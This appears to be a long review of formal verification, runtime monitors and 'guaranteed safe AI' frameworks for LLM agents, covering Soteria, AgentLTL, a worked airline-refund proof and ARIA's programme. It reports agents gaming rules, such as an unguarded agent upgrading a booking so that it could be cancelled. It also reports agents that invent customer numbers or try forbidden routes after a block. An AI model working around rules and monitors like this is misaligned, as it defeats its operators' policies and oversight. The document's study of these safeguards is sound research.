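They count a run as successful only if it is both conformant and useful. A run is conformant if its trace satisfies every rule and every call meets its precondition. It is useful if the environment, such as the airline's database, ends up in the state the task was meant to produce. An agent that cancels the right booking without checking whether any of its flights have been flown is useful but not conformant. An agent that refuses every request can be conformant without being useful.

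### Checking a plan before the first call

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, works in four steps:

1. For each domain, a language model drafts contracts and rules from the written policy. People then check the draft clause by clause and correct it, which took a few hours per benchmark.
2. When a request arrives, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan has states, tool calls that lead from one state to the next, and conditions that decide between branches.
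3. A verifier checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to eight times.
4. A language model carries out the plan. It sees the remaining steps but may choose another call, so a monitor checks each proposed call and blocks any that would break a rule.

Dafny, the verifier also used by IronFleet's developers, works out what must be true in each state of the plan from the postconditions of earlier calls and the conditions on the branches taken. It then checks that every call meets its precondition and that at least one branch is always open, so the plan can't get stuck. To check the rules, it keeps a numbered log of the calls along each path, so it can tell whether one call happened before another by comparing their numbers. Plans may not contain loops, so every path ends.

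Standard procedures such as cancelling a booking have their own verified sub-plans, which a larger plan can use like tools. With these sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning rounds on the airline tasks produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

A monitor alone would enforce many of the same rules, but it judges each call only when the agent makes it. Suppose a customer wants to replace a booking and pay for the new one with two travel certificates, but the airline accepts only one per booking. A monitor would allow the agent to cancel the old booking, then block the new one, leaving the customer with neither. The verifier would reject that plan before the cancellation.

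Liveness rules are harder still for a monitor. One rule in the experiments requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. While the agent is still working, no monitor can determine that this rule has been broken, because the read may come later. The verifier can check that the read occurs on every path.

If no plan passes within eight retries, Soteria continues with the best partly verified one. The model may also depart from a fully verified plan. So for rules that a monitor can enforce, the monitor provides the guarantee about an actual run, and the plan mainly helps the agent finish its task.

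### What the results measure

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for an online shop, and 43 long tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark that involve files, documents and a terminal. They compared it with no guardrail, a language model that judges each call, and two monitors with written rules. The table gives results for two of the models, in percent of tasks.

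| Tasks and model | No guardrail, completed | No guardrail, completed without a violation | Best alternative | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Shop, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Shop, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
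| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

The last two columns count only tasks completed without a violation. Soteria had no violations with any model on any benchmark, while no alternative avoided violations in more than 93 percent of tasks.

The perfect score is unsurprising because the monitor blocks calls that would break a formula, and the evaluation counts violations of the same formulas. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks with verified plans but no monitor, conformance was 80 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 58 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. They also corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the formulas were partly fitted to these tasks.

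The success rates are more informative, but they come from single attempts. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller budget of three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and the rule-based monitor AgentSpec averaged 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. For that model, the plan may add little to a good monitor. Opus gained almost 44 points on the shop tasks, which is too large a gain to dismiss in the same way. Without guardrails, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. The plan specified which call to make next.

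Opus completed 18.6 percent of the Toolathlon tasks with Soteria and 30.2 percent without any guardrail, but most of the unguarded completions broke some rule. Whether that matters depends on the rule. For example, skipping a file check did no harm in a run where the file turned out to be fine.

### Rules, formulas and solvers

AgentSpec uses the simplest kind of rule, which names a kind of action, a condition, and a response such as blocking or logging the action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that AgentSpec prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe actions by coding agents and took only milliseconds per rule. For the comparison above, He and colleagues translated their own formulas into AgentSpec's format. Conformance ranged from 47 to 93 percent, probably because rules about single steps can't express everything the formulas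 require of a whole trace.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal logic to express rules. In this report's notation, □(search → ◇cite) means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. The system scores a finished trace by the weighted share of rules it satisfies, so an agent that breaks one of three equally weighted rules scores 0.67. It can also check a call against the same rules in advance, but only where the trace so far is enough to decide the result, so it can't check the citation rule until the end.

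Elkoussy and Perez tried two ways of intervening. In the milder one, the system blocks a forbidden call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. This improved compliance for five of seven models and slightly lowered it for two strong ones. The stricter version ended a run after repeated violations of the same rule, and for four models it did worse than both the milder version and no intervention. They also used the score as a training reward for a small model, which then did better on procedures it had not seen. A system that lets a repeated violation through gives no guarantee, so AgentLTL seems more useful for measuring and training agents than for proving things about them. Its test tools are also simple arithmetic operations, with no customers or databases.

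Other systems use a solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Elkoussy and Perez mention a system by Winston and colleagues that compiles written policies into such checks. Agent-C, which the survey covers, runs a solver while the language model is writing its call, so that the model produces a permitted call instead of having a forbidden one rejected. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's conformance from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Soteria also uses a solver, inside Dafny, but only before execution. During execution, its monitor only looks things up in the trace, which takes negligible time.

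Agent-C's rise in task completion matters because blocking unsafe actions can keep agents from finishing their tasks. In one study that the survey discusses, a monitor stopped up to 94 percent of unsafe actions by two open-weight models in customer-service tasks, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they invented customer numbers or tried other forbidden routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. Soteria's results on a later version of the same benchmark suggest that blocking reduces task completion much less when the agent has a permitted way to continue, though the models were also different.

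The survey rates the evidence for seven of the nine main claims it assesses, including the verifier tax, at the lowest of four levels, usually because a claim rests on a single study in a narrow domain. It found no approach that is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the original requirements and still lets the agent do its work.

### A refund, proved correct

An airline's refund agent shows what such a proof covers. Suppose the written rule is that a customer gets a full refund only if none of the flights on the booking has been flown, and either the booking is less than 24 hours old or the customer has insurance and is cancelling because of illness or bad weather. As a formula, for every refund call c there must be an earlier lookup l and an earlier check f of the same booking, with

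- f.result = "none flown"
- c.amount = l.price
- l.age < 24 hours, or l.insured and c.reason ∈ {illness, weather}

The agent's plan has five steps:

1. Look up the booking.
2. Check for flown flights. If there are any, refuse.
3. If the booking is less than 24 hours old, go to step 5.
4. If the customer has insurance and gives illness or weather as the reason, go to step 5. Otherwise refuse.
5. Refund the price found in step 1.

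Two of the plan's four paths end in a refusal, at step 2 or step 4. Their traces contain no refund, so the formula, which is about every refund, holds trivially. The other two paths pass through steps 1 and 2, so by step 5 the trace contains a lookup and a check of the same booking, and the check returned "none flown". The refund amount is the price from the lookup. On the path through step 3, the booking is less than 24 hours old, and on the path through step 4, there is insurance and a permitted reason. So the formula holds on every path, whatever the customer writes and whatever the tools return within their contracts.

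### Four wrong refunds

The record may be out of date. Suppose a flight leaves at 9:00, but the airline's database doesn't receive the departure until 9:30. At 9:10 a passenger on board asks for a refund. The check returns "none flown" and the agent refunds $400. Under the contract, the tool returns this answer when no flight has been flown, but the tool can only report that no flight is recorded as flown. He et al. list the accuracy of the contracts among their assumptions. Their monitor compares every result with the tool's postcondition, but in this case it has no information that contradicts the record. A rule that also compares the clock with the scheduled departure would catch the error.

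The booking may also change between the check and the refund. The agent looks up a $400 booking. The customer's husband then phones a human clerk, who cancels the return flight and refunds $200. The agent still refunds the full $400, so the couple receives $600 for a $400 booking. In the formal model of He and colleagues, the environment changes only when the agent calls a tool, so the model can't represent the clerk's refund. Their rule about flown flights also requires an earlier check without limiting how much earlier, so a customer could pass the check in the morning, fly, and collect the refund in the afternoon.

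As in the Remote Agent's deadlock, the world can change between a test and the action that follows it, and a similar remedy applies. If the refund tool rereads the booking and issues the refund in one indivisible step, refusing if the booking has changed since the lookup, the clerk can't change the booking between the check and the refund. This works only for changes that are recorded in the database.

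The customer may lie about the reason. Step 4 tests only whether she said she was ill, so the proof, as with the rescue robot, covers only what the agent has been told. The airline could ask for a doctor's certificate, which replaces the assumption that customers are honest with the assumption that certificates are genuine. The second assumption is probably true more often, but every honest sick customer would have to get a certificate.

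Finally, somebody may have mistranslated the rule. If the last condition of the formula says only "l.age < 24 hours, or l.insured", a plan that refunds an insured customer who has simply changed her mind passes verification. Soteria's published rules seem to contain similar errors. The airline formula lets any insured customer cancel, but a cancellation plan printed in the same paper also requires the reason to be health or weather. Another rule sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but its formula accepts either amount in both cases. A family of four with a delayed flight could receive $400 instead of $200, and the run would count as conformant.

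Language models often make such mistakes when they translate unaided. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. Company policies may be easier or harder to translate. People checked Soteria's formulas, but these two loose ones remained.

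A formula that is too strict is easier to notice than one that is too loose, because customers who are wrongly refused a refund complain, while a loose formula only costs money. Fonseca and colleagues suggest testing for loose specifications by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether the verifier rejects it. If someone deletes the question about the reason from step 4 and the plan still passes, the formula is missing a clause. The seven changed lines exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification in the same way.

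### Customers who learn the rules

The refund proof has one advantage over the proof about the ground robot because it covers any message from the customer, so no lie can take the conversation outside the model. But a customer can still choose whichever permitted conversation pays her the most. If customers learn that claiming illness gets them a refund, more of them will falsely claim it. If the airline measured how many customers lie before it introduced the agent, that figure describes people who did not yet know the rules.

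He and colleagues describe an agent gaming the rules on its own, which they call an unintended workaround. Asked to cancel two bookings, an unguarded agent upgraded one to business class, because business bookings can be cancelled, and then cancelled it. None of their 24 airline formulas seems to forbid the upgrade, so an agent that also checked for flown flights and looked the booking up again could do the same and still count as conformant. A customer could also ask for the upgrade and then the cancellation.

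The shop's rules have a similar weakness. The agent must authenticate a customer before changing an order, but the formula requires only that the agent has looked up a user by e-mail address, or by name and postcode. Many people know those details about a neighbour or a former partner.

Some strategies use several conversations. The airline's four compensation rules do not limit a customer to one payment per flight, so she could ask again the next day. Because each conversation has its own trace, a "once per flight" rule would work only if the agent also consulted a record shared by all conversations, including those with human clerks.

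Other agents make this harder to analyse. A customer's own agent might contact the airline hundreds of times, changing the wording slightly each time, and keep whatever works. Dantas and colleagues point out that checking each agent separately misses collusion, errors that spread from one agent to the next, and agents that trust each other too readily. Only one of the seven systems they compare in detail deals with interactions between agents, and it does so only partly.

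LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production, was the only one of the seven that had been tested against deliberate attacks. It cut the success rate of attacks on a benchmark to 1.75 percent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would still have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

Some proofs do hold against an opponent, such as the hybrid game for ACAS X, which allows the intruder aircraft any manoeuvre within a limit on its acceleration. That limit has a physical basis, but nothing comparable restricts what a person can claim in a chat.

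### Sandboxes and simulated customers

Developers usually test such agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software in which actions have no effect outside. A sandbox can represent the tools well, since it may run the same programs as the real system, but it leaves out the clerk and the late departure record unless somebody adds them. Fonseca and colleagues added similar disturbances when they tested the three verified systems. Their program duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail, and together with their other tests it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A sandbox for the refund agent could change bookings at random between the lookup and the refund.

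The isolation is itself an assumption about the environment. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let models under test reach three real organisations.

Users are harder to simulate. In Soteria's airline and shop tests, the same language model played both the customer and the agent. Like recorded test drives, simulated conversations are an under-approximation, so a fault that appears in one is real. A thousand conversations without a fault are much weaker evidence that the agent is reliable, because the simulated customer has no money at stake and can't exchange information with other customers. Two copies of one model may also understand each other better than the agent would understand a real customer.

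Testers can and should instruct the simulator to lie, but it will tell only the lies that the model generates. Boult and colleagues found this limitation in every generator of novelties. Real customers have more time to find tricks and can share them with others.

An airline can also choose a property that doesn't depend on how its customers behave. Suppose the refund tool blocks any refund that would bring the day's total above $20,000 unless a human approves it. Then the agent can never exceed that limit on its own, whether or not customers are honest, as long as the tool adds correctly and every refund goes through it. The proof no longer shows that each refund is deserved. If a storm grounds half the fleet, honest customers may use up the limit by noon, and the rest will have to wait for human approval.

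## Guaranteed safe AI: a proof against a model of the world

The airline could cap its agent's refunds at $20,000 a day without modelling its customers, because a tool can add up refunds. The harms that people fear most from powerful AI systems, such as a newly designed virus or an attack on a power grid, can't be prevented by capping a running total. A proof that a system will not cause them needs a model of how its actions affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such models and checking AI systems against them. It argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to show a numerical safety guarantee, and that tests alone can't supply one. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

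### Three components

The framework has three parts:

- The world model describes, for every state of the world and every action, what may happen next.
- The safety specification gives each pairing of an agent with a world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm.
- The verifier calculates this number or a bound on it. The system passes if the result falls within a permitted range.

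In the central form S ∥ E ⊨ φ, E is the world model and φ is the specification, but the answer is now a number instead of yes or no.

For a single action, the world model may return several probability distributions. This lets a modeller use a probability when the odds are known, such as how often a lift breaks down, and list the possibilities without odds when they are not, such as what a passer-by will do. The verifier must then assume the worst of the listed possibilities. If a robot's chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000 when the passer-by stands still and 1 in 1,000 when she steps sideways, the verifier reports 1 in 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because they doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable.

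The definition also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to over-approximate those effects where feasible. It therefore includes the premise for which Smith found no theory, Beh(E*) ⊆ Beh(E), and a system whose model omits a relevant effect does not qualify as guaranteed safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would bring if somebody managed to build it.

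| Component | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 1: a black-box simulator; 2: learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physics; 5: no model, because the proof holds in every possible world |
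| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI; 3: handwritten rules for limited properties; 4: logic with neural networks standing for human concepts; 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 6: handwritten rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no numerical guarantee; 1–2: tests | 3–5: randomised tests and automated attacks; 6–7: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 8: a search with known coverage after a finite time; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

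Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a level 9 verifier applied to a level 1 world model gives a rigorous bound on what happens inside a simulator that nobody understands. Few useful properties can meet level 5 of the first scale, which requires them to hold in every possible world. The cruise-control agent's unstructured check came close to level 5, but it proved something only about the agent's beliefs.

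### When the model is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most p as long as the model holds, and that the model fails with probability q. The proof gives no information about what happens after a failure. In the worst case every failure leads to harm, so

risk ≤ p(1 − q) + q

| p (harm while the model holds) | q (model fails) | Risk can be as high as |
|---|---|---|
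| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.0001% |
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger lowers the total from 1.1 to 1.0001 percent, while keeping the weaker proof and making the model ten times more reliable lowers it to 0.2 percent. Once p is well below q, further work on the proof barely reduces the total.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives an example from space flight. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that the Perseverance rover's landing software would not fail from its own bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of that risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

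The risk also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an agent that decides once a second, with ε at one in a million, this lower bound is about 92 percent after a day and 7 percent after 30 days. They suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one. That makes each proof easier, but the combined bound for 30 one-day deployments is still about 7 percent unless somebody improves the model in between.

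Nobody can prove a value for q, so testers have to estimate it. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails in fewer than one run in a million, they need about three million runs without a failure. The proof was supposed to make this much testing unnecessary. Dalrymple and colleagues expect to spread the work over many AI systems, because developers can check them all against one model. This reduces testing only if a new system encounters the same conditions as the earlier ones. A system that takes unusual actions may reach parts of the world where nobody has tested the model, so q depends on the agent as well as on the model.

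### Does the model need every molecule?

Dickson doubts that the physical world can be modelled in enough detail. One of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose is a DNA synthesiser that rejects dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google scientists produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain, so at that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

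Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Starting data can also be a range instead of a measurement.

This answers much of the objection about starting data. The ground robot's proof, for example, needed only a limit on a pedestrian's speed and an interval for the robot's own position. The answer fails where small differences in starting conditions grow quickly, and Ammann accepts that the approach suits well-understood domains that chaotic dynamics do not dominate.

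For the virus, Ammann proposes a much smaller check. It would compare every protein that the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus cannot infect people. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because over-approximations usually reject some safe cases.

Here a narrower question replaces an impossible simulation, but it leaves out some harm. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which needs no viral protein to get in. A virus that kills crops would pass the check too. Even this smaller check may be out of reach. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that the biological proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

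A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that the framework also contains a more modest idea, a synthesiser that provably cannot make any pathogen on a given list. Engineers could probably build one, but it relies on a closed-world assumption, because it treats any pathogen missing from the list as harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems can exist, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. This argument seems too quick, because a system that plans well needs a model good enough only for its own goals, which may leave out side effects that matter to everyone else. The model may also be impossible for humans to audit.

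### Proofs about people

Dickson's hardest case is a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A reader might post its answer online, put it in a speech, or e-mail it to a stranger, so the developers cannot know whose minds they would have to model.

Listing possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities works well when physics limits those behaviours, as it did for the intruder aircraft in the ACAS X game. Physics sets no such limit on how people react to a message. If the model allows any reaction, no message is provably safe, and ruling out some reactions requires knowledge of psychology that nobody has. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

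Ammann largely concedes this objection. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar domains, where individual choices average out. A grid operator can predict the total demand of a million households without knowing when any one of them will boil a kettle. The framework also keeps a dangerous system from talking to people directly, because its outputs must first pass the verifier.

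Restricting the proof to a narrow domain therefore avoids the objection without answering it, and the proof covers fewer of the things people want AI systems to do. Ammann hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad coverage. That might work for securing software and infrastructure, but it would not help with an AI system that people use to write, advise and persuade.

### Monitors, estimates and help from AI

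Dickson also accuses the framework's supporters of promising zero failure rates for complex systems in the physical world. Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, described below, replied that the specification can include a probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a zero failure rate. He is right about the framework, although a reader could reasonably expect more from the word "guaranteed".

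Runtime checks act on q directly. Dalrymple and colleagues want a runtime monitor that can hand over to a backup system. In their self-driving car example, the backup has a smaller specification and a model that assumes less. If the handover prevented harm in nine out of ten model failures, the 1 percent in the table would fall to about 0.1 percent. Another commenter on Ammann's reply objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, but the guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks whether its condition holds.

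An electricity grid may be able to return to a safe state after an alarm, but a synthesiser that has already shipped a dangerous sequence cannot, because people may be ill by the time anyone notices that the model was wrong.

The last reply is that AI will make all this easier. Dickson accepts that AI helps with proofs but sees little evidence that it helps with models, which have already taken experts millions of hours. He expects that only a superhuman system could change this, and that by then it would be too late. According to Ammann, success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26 to 63 percent in one year. She expects AI assistants for modelling to follow, with people auditing the results, much as programmers already use AI to write code.

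A small, trusted program can reject a wrong proof, so it hardly matters who or what wrote the proof, but no such program can check whether a model matches the world. AI can draft a model and look for surprising consequences, which should speed up the experts' work, but someone still has to compare the model with the world. On this point Dickson's objection seems only partly answered.

He also asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware, which could confirm this for a chip but would not reveal whether a valve or a motor has worn out since the proof.

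### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds high-risk research, is testing the framework. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper", a verifier that would check an AI system's outputs before they took effect in the world. ARIA wanted to show that AI used this way could bring large economic benefits in domains such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials, and so persuade others that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

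The plan had three strands: tools for writing models and proofs, machine-learning teams to train AI systems to use the tools, and applications. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple says he stopped the second strand shortly before the deadline for applying because every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought most of the needed abilities would soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for this strand to the tools.

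ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Its programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI had advanced fast enough to falsify the hypothesis that high-risk systems might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anybody can use an equally capable system without one. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser.

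The results so far are preparatory. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising applications, which it is now developing with industrial partners. ARIA has also chosen eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In its account of this work, ARIA mentions no physical system that runs under a numerical guarantee.

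ARIA cites urgency and the faster feedback that software offers as its reasons for the change. The change also moves the programme to an environment that is easier to model, because tool contracts and network protocols already describe much of what can happen. In an earlier DARPA programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware, so q is not zero for software either. The programme will probably provide little evidence for or against the claim that the framework can handle physical and social systems.

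Ammann expects that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds tools that help people audit them.

### World models that report their own reliability

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that an agent should estimate for itself where its model can be trusted. The agent learns from experience a model of its surroundings that is simple enough for a model checker to analyze. Each learned abstraction has a reliability measure, which estimates how far its predictions may be from the truth. The agent updates this estimate as it gathers data, and the verifier uses it to decide which plans to certify.

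Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must not hit workers or other robots. It has trained mostly in the main corridor. It then finds a shortcut that it has rarely visited. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the robot has never met one there. A verifier would approve the route unless it had a reliability measure, in which case it should mark the route as uncertified.

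Planning makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose the model misjudges one route in a hundred, and that route looks fast because the model leaves out the forklifts that slow traffic there. A planner that picks the fastest of a hundred routes will probably pick that one, so the chance that the model is wrong about the chosen route is far above 1 percent. Ammann suggests a defence against an AI system that deliberately exploits its freedom to choose a solution. If the verifier also proves that a solution is the only correct one, the system can only supply it or decline, which gives it one bit of influence. Few deliveries have only one acceptable route, though, and a choice among a thousand gives the system about ten bits.

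Delgrange also describes what should happen when the model fails. Suppose something blocks a corridor that the robot's task description relies on.

1. A language model proposes a revised specification, based on human instructions or on what the robot has observed.
2. It writes a program in a formal modelling language that describes how the warehouse now seems to work.
3. The verifier checks the program against the specification and reports any counterexamples.
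4. The language model corrects the program, and the robot uses it to plan a route that avoids the blocked corridor.
5. The robot carries out part of the task, collects new observations and repeats the process.

This is Langley's programme of diagnosis and repair with a proof at the end of each round. Its weak point is that the language model writes both the specification and the model of the world. If it drops a rule that blocks the proof, such as one that keeps robots out of a repair bay, the proof succeeds and the robot drives through the bay. Delgrange suggests rewarding the language model whenever verification succeeds, which could make this worse, because proofs are easiest in a model of the world where little can go wrong. The loop should at least be unable to edit the rule against collisions.

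No experiment yet supports the proposal as a whole. Delgrange presents it as a vision, in a conference track for such ideas, and cites earlier results for some of its parts, such as learning world models with a measurable abstraction error and combining separately verified behaviours into larger ones. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume that the data no longer change or that the agent has explored everything. Repeated verification may also be too slow, and errors in the abstraction or the specification may grow from one round to the next.

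The reliability measure addresses q, the term that matters most in the risk calculation, and it should work for places the robot has seldom visited. Changes in familiar places are harder to detect. If the warehouse starts sending forklifts down the main corridor tomorrow, the robot will still rate its model of that corridor as highly reliable in the morning.
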